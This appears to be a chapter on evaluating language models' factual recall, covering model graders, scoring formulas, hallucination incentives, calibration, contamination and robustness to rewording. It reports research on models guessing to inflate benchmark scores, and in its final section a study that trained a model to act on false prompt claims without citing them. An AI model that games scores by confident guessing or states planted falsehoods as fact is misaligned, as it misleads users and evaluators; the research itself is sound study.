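Lelièvre and colleagues graded each short answer with three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and took the majority verdict. All three agreed on 97.0% of the responses about Kiswahili and 92.1% of those about English. The team also checked whether any grader favoured models from its own company by counting how often it accepted a response that the other two had rejected. They found no meaningful effect.

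If three graders each misgraded 3% of responses, and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would misgrade only about 0.3%. In practice, graders make many of the same mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a study of a fast judging model called Jev, which scored answers against written criteria. When Jev was confident and wrong, about 96% of verdicts from language models made the same mistake, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were unrelated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median of three language models' scores did worse than the best single model in four of seven comparisons, though the difference was statistically significant in only one.

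Graders' errors may overlap less on short facts than on written criteria, because checking the name of a capital city takes less judgement. But three graders using the same incomplete answer key will still reject the same valid answers. Voting mainly removes random errors and errors specific to one model. Split votes are also an easy way to find responses worth reading.

### A working procedure

It makes sense to run exact match first and send only the misses to a model, as Ho and colleagues did. This prevents a grader that ignores the key from rejecting short answers that match it. If the gold answer and the response are both "Ciudad de la Paz", exact match accepts the response even if the grader learned a different answer in training.

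Two or three grader models from different companies can then grade the misses, and a person reads the answers on which the graders disagree. For a test with thousands of questions, the tester also needs a hand-labelled sample to find out how often the graders are wrong.

That sample should include responses on which the graders agreed, because they can make the same mistake. Feng and colleagues labelled all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three other model graders, plus 233 chosen at random from the remaining 831. When calculating error rates, they counted each of the 233 about 3.6 times so that disputed answers didn't dominate the result. The people labelling shouldn't see the grader's verdict. It also helps if they record separately whether the response matches the key, which is used to measure the grader's errors, and whether it is true, which helps find errors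 in the key.

The sample gives two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of correct responses that the grader marks correct, and the false-positive rate is the share of other responses that it marks correct. If p is the model's real accuracy, the grader's "correct" verdicts come from both groups:

observed rate = p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides gives

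observed rate − false-positive rate = p × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

and so

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the grader marks 55% of responses correct, with a true-positive rate of 0.97 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. Then the model's accuracy, p, is (0.55 − 0.02) / (0.97 − 0.02) = 0.53 / 0.95, or about 55.8%, slightly higher than the grader's 55%.

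Whether to correct a score up or down depends on the score. With these error rates, a model whose real accuracy is 40% also gets an observed score of 40%, because the grader rejects as many correct responses as it accepts wrong ones. The observed score is too high for models with a real accuracy below 40% and too low for those above it.

Suppose exact match goes first and accepts 400 of 1,000 responses, and the grader then accepts 150 of the other 600, for the same total of 55%. The grader has accepted only 25% of the responses it handled, which the formula corrects to 24.2%, or about 145 responses. The corrected accuracy is then 54.5%, lower than the raw score. The tester should therefore measure the grader's error rates only on responses that exact match rejects, which are also likely to be harder to grade than the full set.

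Correcting a score with error rates estimated from a small sample can add more error than it removes. If the true-positive rate of 0.97 came from 100 correct responses, the real rate could plausibly be from 0.92 to 0.99. Using those values in the first example gives an accuracy between 54.6% and 58.9%, a range several times larger than the correction. With a good grader and a small sample, reporting the raw score alongside the estimated error rates is more honest.

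The correction is more valuable when the grader has different error rates for two models. If the error rates are the same, they can't change which model scores higher. But suppose two models are both 60% accurate, and the grader accepts 97% of the first model's correct responses and only 90% of the second's, perhaps because the second model writes long, hedged replies. With a false-positive rate of 0.02 for both, they score 59.0% and 54.8%. A tester who labels responses from only one of the models can't tell that the grader caused this gap.

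## Turning grades into a score

After a grader has marked every response correct, incorrect or not attempted, the tester usually wants to combine the three counts into one score. Depending on the score, two models can look equally good even though one gives far more wrong answers. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues reported an F-score of 28.3 for Claude Opus 4 and 28.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Claude Opus 4 answered 16.3% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 69.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

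### Four formulas

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number of questions the model declined. The four common scores are:

accuracy = c / (c + i + n)

accuracy when attempted = c / (c + i)

F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

penalty score = (c − k × i) / (c + i + n)

The third formula is the harmonic mean of the first two, simplified. The fourth gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a declined question, and −k for a wrong answer, where the tester chooses k.

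| Percentages, SimpleQA Verified | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Wrong | 16.3 | 69.1 |
| Declined | 64.5 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy when attempted | 54.1 | 28.7 |
| F-score | 28.3 | 28.2 |
| Penalty score, k = 1 | 2.9 | −41.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has higher accuracy but much lower accuracy when attempted, and the two differences happen to cancel in the F-score. Accuracy when attempted isn't enough on its own either, since a model that correctly answers one easy question and declines the other 999 scores 100%.

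### When a guess pays

Suppose a model can either decline a question or guess, with a chance q of being right. It should always guess under plain accuracy, because a wrong answer scores the same as a declined one. Under accuracy when attempted, it should guess only if q is higher than its current score.

The F-score is less obvious. Write D for the bottom of the fraction, 2c + 2i + n. A guess takes one question out of n and adds it to c or i, which the formula counts twice, so D grows by 1 whether the guess is right or wrong. The top grows by 2 if the guess is right, or by 2q on average. The guess therefore raises the expected F-score if

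(2c + 2q) / (D + 1) > 2c / D

Multiplying out gives 2qD > 2c, and so

q > c / D = F / 2

A guess raises a model's F-score, on average, if its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. Because the F-score can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 50%, and on a hard test it is far lower. Wei and colleagues were right to warn that the F-score encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least half sure of its answer, but it also rewards less certain guesses. The threshold is lowest for the weakest models. One with an F-score of 30% gains from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right.

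The same condition applies to many guesses at once if q is their average chance of being correct. For Claude Opus 4, the threshold is about 14%. If it had guessed at all 645 questions it declined and got 20% right, it would have had 129 more correct answers. Its F-score would have risen from 28.3 to 32.1, and its wrong answers from 16.3% to 67.9% of all questions.

Real guesses are sometimes worse than that. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on the original SimpleQA twice, once with the bare questions and once after telling it that errors carried no penalty. The share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, while correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right. That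 raised its accuracy but was below the F/2 threshold of 11.7%, so its F-score fell from 23.4 to 22.0.

### Charging for wrong answers

With a penalty, a guess earns q points on average from being right and loses k(1 − q) from being wrong. It beats declining if

q − k(1 − q) > 0

which rearranges to

q > k / (1 + k)

A penalty of 1 sets the bar at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. To set the bar at a chosen level t, the tester uses k = t / (1 − t). (The paper that made this scheme well known, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prints a penalty of 2 for a bar of 75%. The formula gives 3, which is the figure in the 2026 paper.)

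Unlike F/2, this threshold doesn't depend on the model's performance on other questions. If Claude Opus 4 had made those 645 guesses under a penalty of 1, its score would have dropped from 2.9 to −35.8. Giving a fraction t of a point for declining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentives, and some people find it easier to follow.

Choosing k is difficult. Wei and colleagues called any choice somewhat arbitrary. At k = 9, a model needs to get more than 90% of its attempted answers right to score above zero, and none of the eight models they tested in 2024 came close. The right value also depends on what the model is used for. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

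### The case that tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, uses this arithmetic to explain in two stages why models state plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinate".

The first is about pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them by seeing them. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, a model that has learned how people write about birthdays will still produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the rate of such errors after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the number of things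 seen only once is a good guide to how much remains unseen. Countries' capitals appear many times, so the theorem gives no minimum error rate for them.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead, and the second stage of the explanation is why it often doesn't. If two models know the same facts, but one declines when unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser scores higher on a test of accuracy. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and between models, so they tend to favour models that guess. A few specialist tests for hallucination can't outweigh this, so Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the mainstream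 tests and stating those penalties in the prompt.

In an experiment in the 2026 paper, four models answered each SimpleQA question twice, and each model then judged whether its own two answers agreed and declined to answer if they didn't. When the prompt contained only the question, this reduced both wrong answers and accuracy for all four models. The accuracy of xAI's Grok 4 fell from 49% to 36%, but its penalty score at k = 1 rose from 2 to 21, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a technique that improved the score. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the technique improved the score at every penalty. The improvement at a penalty of zero is less surprising, though, because Kalai and colleagues had changed the technique there so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.

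Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but the claim about developers is harder to establish, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Companies that compete on the same leaderboards produce models that decline at very different rates, which we would not expect if leaderboards were the decisive influence. On SimpleQA Verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of questions and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini declined 59.6%, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined 0.7%. Developers can evidently train a cautious model and accept the lower accuracy. Other evidence supports the claim about developers: *AbstentionBench*, a test built around unanswerable questions, found that training models to reason made them decline 24% less often on average. That fits the idea that rewarding only right answers teaches models to guess.

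OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, adds that better models won't solve the problem. Some questions have no findable answer, so accuracy will never reach 100%, but a model can always decline to answer.

### Whether models heed a stated penalty

The remedy works only if models change their behaviour when the prompt states a penalty. In the 2026 experiment, models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

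Other tests found that penalties for wrong answers had almost no effect on whether models answered. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told recent models the penalty, allowed them to decline and asked them to maximise their score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they hardly ever declined at any penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found much the same, and scores became strongly negative as penalties grew. The models' choices about whether to answer didn't follow their stated confidence. Mathematics may partly explain the difference from SimpleQA, since a model that has just worked through a problem has more reason to trust its answer than one trying to remember an obscure date.

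Models also seem to have their own confidence threshold for answering when the prompt doesn't set one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its answers, adjusted to match its real error rate. With no instruction about when to decline, GPT-4o became more likely to answer than to decline at a confidence of about 77%. Under k/(1 + k), that corresponds to a penalty of about 3.3.

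Training can make a model more responsive to the penalty. An earlier attempt to train one model on many different penalties had failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a step in the training method. The method generates several responses to each question, compares their rewards, and divides the differences by the spread of the rewards. If a group of responses contains only right and wrong answers, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 9 has exactly the same effect on training as a penalty of 1.

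They removed the division. They also shrank all the rewards at high targets as training went on, so that the very large penalties wouldn't outweigh everything else. This left the confidence needed to justify answering unchanged. When the prompt set a target of 10% accuracy on attempted questions, their 4-billion-parameter model declined about 19% of questions across eight tests. When the target was 90%, it declined about 49%. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still about nine points short of the higher target.

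### Why Epoch AI tells models to guess

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, appears to have taken the opposite approach in its own runs of SimpleQA Verified. On 27 August 2026 it began adding an instruction to every question. The instruction starts with "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. Epoch chose the wording by testing nine candidates, along with no instruction at all, on 12 models, using all 1,000 questions each time. It also withdrew its older scores.

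The reason was that models differed widely in how often they declined to answer. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. A ranking by accuracy would have partly measured how willing each model was to answer. With the instruction, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1% among the models Epoch AI retested.

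Epoch AI reports plain accuracy, which it finds easier to interpret than the F-score. The choice hardly matters once models stop declining to answer, because when n is zero the F-score becomes 2c / (2c + 2i), which equals both accuracy and accuracy when attempted.

This is closer to Kalai and colleagues' proposal than it looks, because they also want the prompt to state the scoring rule, and one of the rules they suggest is "no penalty, so make your best guess". Their results show why stating the rule matters. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of SimpleQA right with the bare questions and 46% when told that errors carried no penalty, while the other three models gained at most one point.

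The practices answer different questions:

| The tester wants to know | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How many of these facts can the model produce if pressed? | Tell it to guess | Accuracy |
| Can it hold back when errors are costly? | State the penalty | Penalty score, at several values of k |
| What will an ordinary user see? | The bare question | Correct, wrong and declined, reported separately |

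The first row suits Epoch AI, which uses its scores to help compare the general capability of many models. Someone choosing a model to answer customers' questions needs the other two rows. Kalai and colleagues concede that asking questions without stating a penalty is useful, since real users seldom state one.

Telling a model to guess means that some of its correct answers will be lucky. Blind guesses rarely succeed on SimpleQA, where the answer may be any name or date, but they would often succeed on a test of capitals, because in most countries the capital is also the largest city. For capitals, it makes sense to run one prompt that tells the model to guess and another that lets it decline, and to look at which countries it declines.

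### Stated confidence and calibration

Declining to answer is a crude way to express doubt, because a model that is 45% sure and one that is 5% sure may both say "I don't know". A tester can ask for a percentage instead. Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a confidence from 0% to 100%, then compared the stated confidence with how often the guesses were right. A model is well calibrated if the two match, so that about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct.

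All four OpenAI models tested were more accurate when they stated more confidence, but their stated confidence was consistently higher than their accuracy. GPT-4o and o1-preview were better calibrated than their smaller versions. In the test with 100 repeated attempts, how often o1-preview gave an answer roughly matched how often that answer was correct.

The usual summary is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped by stated confidence and each group weighted by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a stated confidence of 90% and gets 36 right (60%), and gives another 40 with a stated confidence of 50% and gets 16 right (40%). The gaps are 30 and 10 points, so the weighted average is 22 points.

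A low calibration error doesn't make a model reliable, so calibration error is best reported alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, while one that is always right but states 0% has the worst possible calibration.

Good confidence figures let the tester decide when the model should decline. The tester can discard every answer whose stated confidence is below k/(1 + k), for whatever k the use requires, without rerunning the model. The same figures allow a fairer comparison of models that decline at different rates. The tester could compare each model's most confident 35.5% of answers, rather than Claude Opus 4's best 35.5% with nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

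*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses this kind of matching to compare methods of making one model decline questions. When every method answers the same share of questions, a method can reduce errors only by getting more questions right or by choosing better which ones to decline. For example, a model that would get 40 of 100 questions wrong might decline 20. If it picks them at random, it avoids about 8 wrong answers, and about 32 of its 80 remaining answers (40%) are wrong. If it would have gotten 15 of the 20 wrong, 25 of the remaining 80 (31%) are wrong.

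### How far a score could be off by chance

A test samples a few questions from all those the tester might have asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a model gets a share p of N questions right, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

For a score of 55% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1000), or 1.57 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times that in each direction, or about ±3 points. With SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, it would be about ±1.5 points. However, SimpleQA contains near-copies, such as the questions on Colombian towns, so it is less informative than the same number of independent questions would be.

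Accuracy when attempted is less certain for a model that attempts fewer questions. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 355 questions on SimpleQA Verified, so its accuracy of 54.1% on those questions could be off by about 5 points in either direction.

Comparing two models needs a different calculation, because they answered the same questions. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.3% right and OpenAI's o3 got 51.6%. Their separate intervals overlap, but this doesn't settle whether the gap of 3.7 points is real. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't affect the gap. Only the others do. If a is the number that only the first model got right and b the number that only the second did, the standard error of the gap is

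√(a + b − (a − b)² / N) / N

Suppose Gemini alone was right on 100 questions and o3 alone on 63. The gap is then 3.7 points, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, and is unlikely to be due to chance. If the numbers were 250 and 213, the gap would be the same, but the margin of error would be 4.2 points and chance could easily explain the gap. Test-makers should therefore publish the grade for each question as well as the totals.

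None of this applies in the same way to the 195 capitals, because they are the whole list and there is no larger set to generalise to. The model's score can still vary between runs if its output is partly random, and the tester can measure that variation by repeating the test.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its questions and answers were in the model's training text. SimpleQA has been public since 2024, and copies of its questions and answers are on the code and data hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face. Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct model is contaminated on SimpleQA Verified. Epoch AI also blocks automated visitors from the pages where it shows questions and graded answers, to avoid adding to contamination.

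Contamination is a subtler fault in a test of recall than in a test of reasoning, because models are supposed to learn facts from their training data. A model can legitimately learn about a Colombian town from its Wikipedia page. Training on the test questions is a problem because a tester uses, say, 1,000 of them to estimate how well a model knows millions of similar facts. A model that memorised the answer key can recall those 1,000 facts, but its score will overestimate how well it knows the rest.

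Haas and colleagues corrected some of SimpleQA's gold answers, so a tester can easily check whether a model has seen the original key by looking for the old mistakes in its answers. A few matches are weak evidence, since the model may have read the same unreliable page as the question writer. If it gives most of the mistaken answers, it has probably seen the key. Writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the model's scores on the old and new questions is more convincing but takes more work.

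### Recent scores, with and without search

The table shows SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues collected in February 2026, using default settings and apparently without search. They reported accuracy and the penalty score at k = 1. Subtracting the penalty score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Penalty score, k = 1 | Accuracy when told errors cost nothing |
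|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 43 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 5 | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 2 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 7 | 46% |

Claude Opus 4.5 is last by accuracy and second by penalty score. Gemini 3 Pro leads on both, and its 71% is much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2025 F-score of 55.1 on the same questions. Stronger models are now available, so these figures from early 2026 are probably too low for current models.

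Scores with search belong in a separate list, because a model that searches can look up the answers and may find a published copy of the key. Public trackers sometimes mix scores with and without search. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 44 models on SimpleQA by the scores their developers reported. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ranks first with 97.1%, and the average is 37.8%. The top score almost certainly involved search, because it is far above any closed-book result in the table and about as high as the errors in SimpleQA's answer key allow.

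## Checking that the model knows the fact and not only one wording

Most published scores come from asking each question once, in one wording. If a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, it may have guessed, or it may be able to produce the fact only when the question is worded in a similar way. A model that answers "Sydney" may still give the correct answer if the tester rephrases the question. A single response is therefore weak evidence of whether the model knows the fact.

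Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how often the wording matters. They had GPT-4.1 Mini paraphrase each question, discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original wording or failed either of two automatic checks for equal meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models. They also turned off random sampling, so that a change in the answer should come from the wording. On 1,129 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 37.4% on average across all the wordings. But on 29.7% of the questions, answers to at least two wordings got different grades. The average barely changed because the gains and losses from rewording roughly cancelled out.

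That 29.7% overstates how often recall failed, because it also counts changes from a wrong answer to "I don't know". The smaller model Qwen 3 1.7B got about 1% of the questions right, but its grade changed on 47.2% of them, so most of those changes must have been between wrong answers and abstentions. A few paraphrases may also have slightly changed the question's meaning. When people checked about 1,250 pairs, agreement that both questions meant the same thing ranged from 92% to 98% across the datasets.

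### A protocol for one capital

For a capital, a tester can cover the main kinds of variation with seven request forms:

| Request form | Example | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra |
| Another wording | Name Australia's capital city. | Canberra |
| Another layout | Australia – capital: | Canberra |
| Reverse question | Canberra is the capital of which country? | Australia |
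| Another language | Quelle est la capitale de l'Australie ? | Canberra |
| Embedded question | Tomas lands in Australia and heads for the country's capital. Which city does he go to? | Canberra |
| Longer task | Write a short introduction to Australia, including its capital, currency and largest city. | Canberra, named as the capital |

Each request should go into a new conversation, since a model that has just written "Canberra" can copy it. The answer key needs aliases in every language used, such as Pékin for Beijing. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) changed only the name of the subject in each question and found that 13 models handled spelling variants well but alternative names and abbreviations much less well. A model might therefore do better with Myanmar than with Burma, or the reverse, so questions about countries with two common names are worth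 asking under both.

The tester should also repeat each request several times at the model's normal level of randomness. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, collected eight responses to each question and counted the question as passed if more than half of the gradable responses were correct. They counted a fact as known only if the model passed four questions about it, two direct and two reversed. Eight responses are enough to catch most lucky guesses, but borderline results will still vary between tests. If a model has a 60% chance of answering "Canberra" each time, it will pass that question in about 59% of tests.

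### Reporting the facts that survive every form

Suppose a tester asks for each of the 195 capitals in five forms, and the model gets 193, 191, 189, 187 and 180 right. Its average is 188, or 96.4%, and it gives 35 wrong answers in total. If the 15 countries it misses in the last form include all those it misses in the others, it gets 180 countries (92.3%) right in every form. If the 35 wrong answers fall on 35 different countries, it gets only 160 (82.1%) right in every form. The average is the same in both cases, so the tester needs to report the share of facts correct in every form as well.

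Faghih and colleagues also report the share correct in at least one form, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on what the model knows. This figure needs more caution because guessing inflates it. A model that guesses at random between Sydney and Canberra each time has a 97% chance of getting at least one of five forms right and a 3% chance of getting all five. Adding forms can only raise the "at least one" figure and lower the "every form" figure, so neither means much unless the tester also reports the number of forms. Publishing the result for each form also helps. If a model gets 15 countries wrong only in the longer task, the problem probably lies with long answers rather than with its knowledge of those countries.

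### The request-form experiment

The two models that differed sharply on the list layout were copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model. Jang and colleagues trained them in two stages on 2,000 invented country–capital pairs.

In the first stage, both copies were trained on the same 1,000 pairs. The statement-only model received them only as sentences of the form "The capital of A is B." The five-form model received them as statements, entries such as "Capital of A: B", questions with answers, short dialogues and instructions to name the capital. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on the other 1,000 pairs, all written as statements. Jang and colleagues then tested 300 of the second-stage pairs in eight forms. The table gives the percentage of capitals that each copy produced exactly, averaged over eight training runs.

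| Request | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Neither copy had seen the list form in the last row during either stage. The statement-only model still scored zero on it after four times as much second-stage training, so weak learning doesn't explain the failure. The ending of the request mattered most. In a version of the experiment with five kinds of fact, changing the end of the list request from a colon to "is" raised the statement-only model's score on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. The pairs in the first stage didn't have to be true. When Jang and colleagues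 matched each country with another country's capital in that stage, the model later retrieved 63.9% of the new capitals through the list form. After first-stage training on currencies, it retrieved 90.0%.

The most direct evidence comes from swapping the model's internal states between the two wordings. Jang and colleagues took the state just before the model completed the statement and used it to replace the corresponding state in the list request. The statement-only model's score on the list form rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap cut its score on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. The model had stored the capitals, but the list request did not retrieve them.

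The list form counts as unseen, but it is just the entry "Capital of A: B" with a hyphen in front. The two forms that shared no pair of neighbouring words or symbols with the earlier training, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", improved far less. So the five-form model hadn't learned to retrieve a capital from every reasonable wording of the request.

All the models in the study had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and they learned the facts through brief extra training on uniform sentences. The gap varied even among these models, and Qwen2.5-1.5B retrieved 60.3% of capitals through the list form without any help. A large chat model's training data includes Canberra in many different sentences, so a tester should expect scattered failures rather than a drop from 98% to zero.

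### Asking in reverse

A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, a failure known as the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". When asked the reverse, such as who Bob's wife is, the model was almost never right. Changing the training data raised its success rate to 50%. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that a model learns the reverse direction only if training makes it predict the first name as well as the second. Even then, it seems to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact.

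Large models still show a milder version of this problem. Calderon and colleagues identified facts that they had reason to think GPT-5 had stored. Without reasoning first, the model recalled 82.9% of these when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. With multiple-choice options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could often recognise an answer that they failed to produce. The gap should be small for capitals, since ordinary text often puts the city first, as in "Canberra, the capital of Australia". Failing the reverse question is therefore more surprising for a well-known capital than for a band's first concert.

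### Other languages and longer tasks

Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, asked 14 open models roughly 800 questions in each of 13 languages. The answer was always a country, as in "In which country is Mumbai located?" Llama-3-70B was wrong 2.4% of the time when the question was in the language associated with the right country, and 9.9% otherwise. For the much smaller Llama-3-8B, the figures were 4.6% and 25.8%.

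Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that models store many facts separately by language. They may be right, but their design doesn't rule out another explanation. When a question in Japanese is about something Japanese, the answer is Japan, so a model that tends to name the country where the language is spoken will answer correctly even if it doesn't recall the fact. A capitals test mostly avoids this problem, because the language of the question doesn't give away the city. Comparing results for Australia and France, each in English and French, would still help to distinguish a general weakness in one language from a fact that the model recalls in only one language.

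Embedding the question in a small story also lowers accuracy. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, compared direct questions with two-sentence scenarios much like the one about Tomas, in five languages and nine models of up to 12 billion parameters. Accuracy fell most for three kinds of fact, including capitals, and hardly changed for continents, perhaps because there are so few to choose from. Larger models generally lost less accuracy. Using real names instead of made-up ones had no consistent effect. The grading may account for some of the loss, because a response counted as correct only if it began with the gold answer, so "Tomas goes to Canberra" would fail. Each prompt included three sample answers, which should have limited that problem.

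In a longer task, the model has to produce the fact along with others. Ul Islam and colleagues asked five questions about one topic separately, then all together in a single query. The two grades matched for 73% to 78% of facts in almost every model. These rates overstate consistency, because two wrong answers count as agreement even if they differ. If a model gets 45% right in short answers and 40% in long ones, and the two are unrelated, the grades will still match 51% of the time (0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60). In every model, more facts were wrong both times than right both times.

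In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. It was 57% after four correct answers in a row and 24% after three errors in a row. Ul Islam and colleagues call this momentum, meaning that a correct answer makes the next one more likely to be correct, and an error makes another error more likely. But half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so four correct answers in a row may just mean that the topic was popular. A tester can check whether position matters by reordering the items, for example by asking for Australia's capital first in one version and last in another.

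### A false capital in the prompt

Unlike the prompts described so far, those in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) contradicted what the model had learned. For example, a prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. Pairing each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others gave 62,992 prompts. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick counted how often a model answered with the city in the prompt and how often with the capital it had memorised.

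The models, from the Pythia and GPT-2 families, were more likely to answer "Warsaw" if the country appeared often in the training text, and less likely to use the false city if that city was well known. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, relied more on memory. Yu and colleagues also found a single component of one model that promoted the memorised city. Reversing its effect raised the share of answers using the false city to 88%.

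Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the work with 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters, 218 countries and 47,299 prompts. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory, but other findings held only in part. The link between reliance on memory and how common the country's name is was clear in 17 of the 31 models and absent in the two largest Qwen3 models. Further training to turn a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect. It made one group of Ministral models 41 points more likely to give the true capital and the Qwen3 models 10 points less likely.

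Wording had the largest effect. After the same false statement, how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer differed by 95 percentage points depending on whether the prompt ended with a question or with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question made one Pythia model answer with the false city 93% of the time, up from 29%, but the same kind of filler made many newer models do so less often. A rate measured with one template is therefore weak evidence of how readily a model accepts false information in general.

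Fouilhé and colleagues also asked for each fact with no false statement in the prompt, which is the most useful addition for a tester. Small models almost never gave the correct author of a book when the prompt named a false one. But Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author without the false statement either, so their answers don't show that they followed the prompt over what they remembered. For capitals, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got 85% or more right without the false statement, so when they answered "London" for Poland, it usually wasn't because they didn't know the capital.

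Following the prompt is sometimes correct. A user might tell an older model that Equatorial Guinea moved its capital in 2026 and want it to use that fact. The test shows whether the model relied on the prompt or on what it recalled, but the tester has to decide whether that was the right choice.

### Using the claim in a travel plan

A model that repeats "London" may only be copying a nearby word. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tested whether models also act on a false claim. One of their claims put Canada's capital in New York City, and New York City in the Himalayas. Without asking directly for the capital, they requested:

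- a travel itinerary for Canada's capital that takes account of climate, terrain and altitude
- the name of the highest national capital in North America
- an estimate of how many metres above sea level Canada's capital sits

A model relying on what it learned in training would plan a trip to Ottawa, name Mexico City, and give an altitude of under 100 metres, while a model using the claim would suggest packing for the mountains.

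Sutradhar and Roger report averages over 25 false facts. When the ordinary Qwen3-8B went along with a claim, it nearly always attributed the claim to the prompt. In a check on 80 other facts, it acted on 30% of the claims, but only 8% of responses did so without mentioning the source. They then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact. On simple questions about new false facts, the share of responses that acted on the claim without citing it rose from 9% to 86%. Claims that contradict strong general knowledge, as the one about Canada does, were among the hardest to get the model to maintain when a user pushed back.

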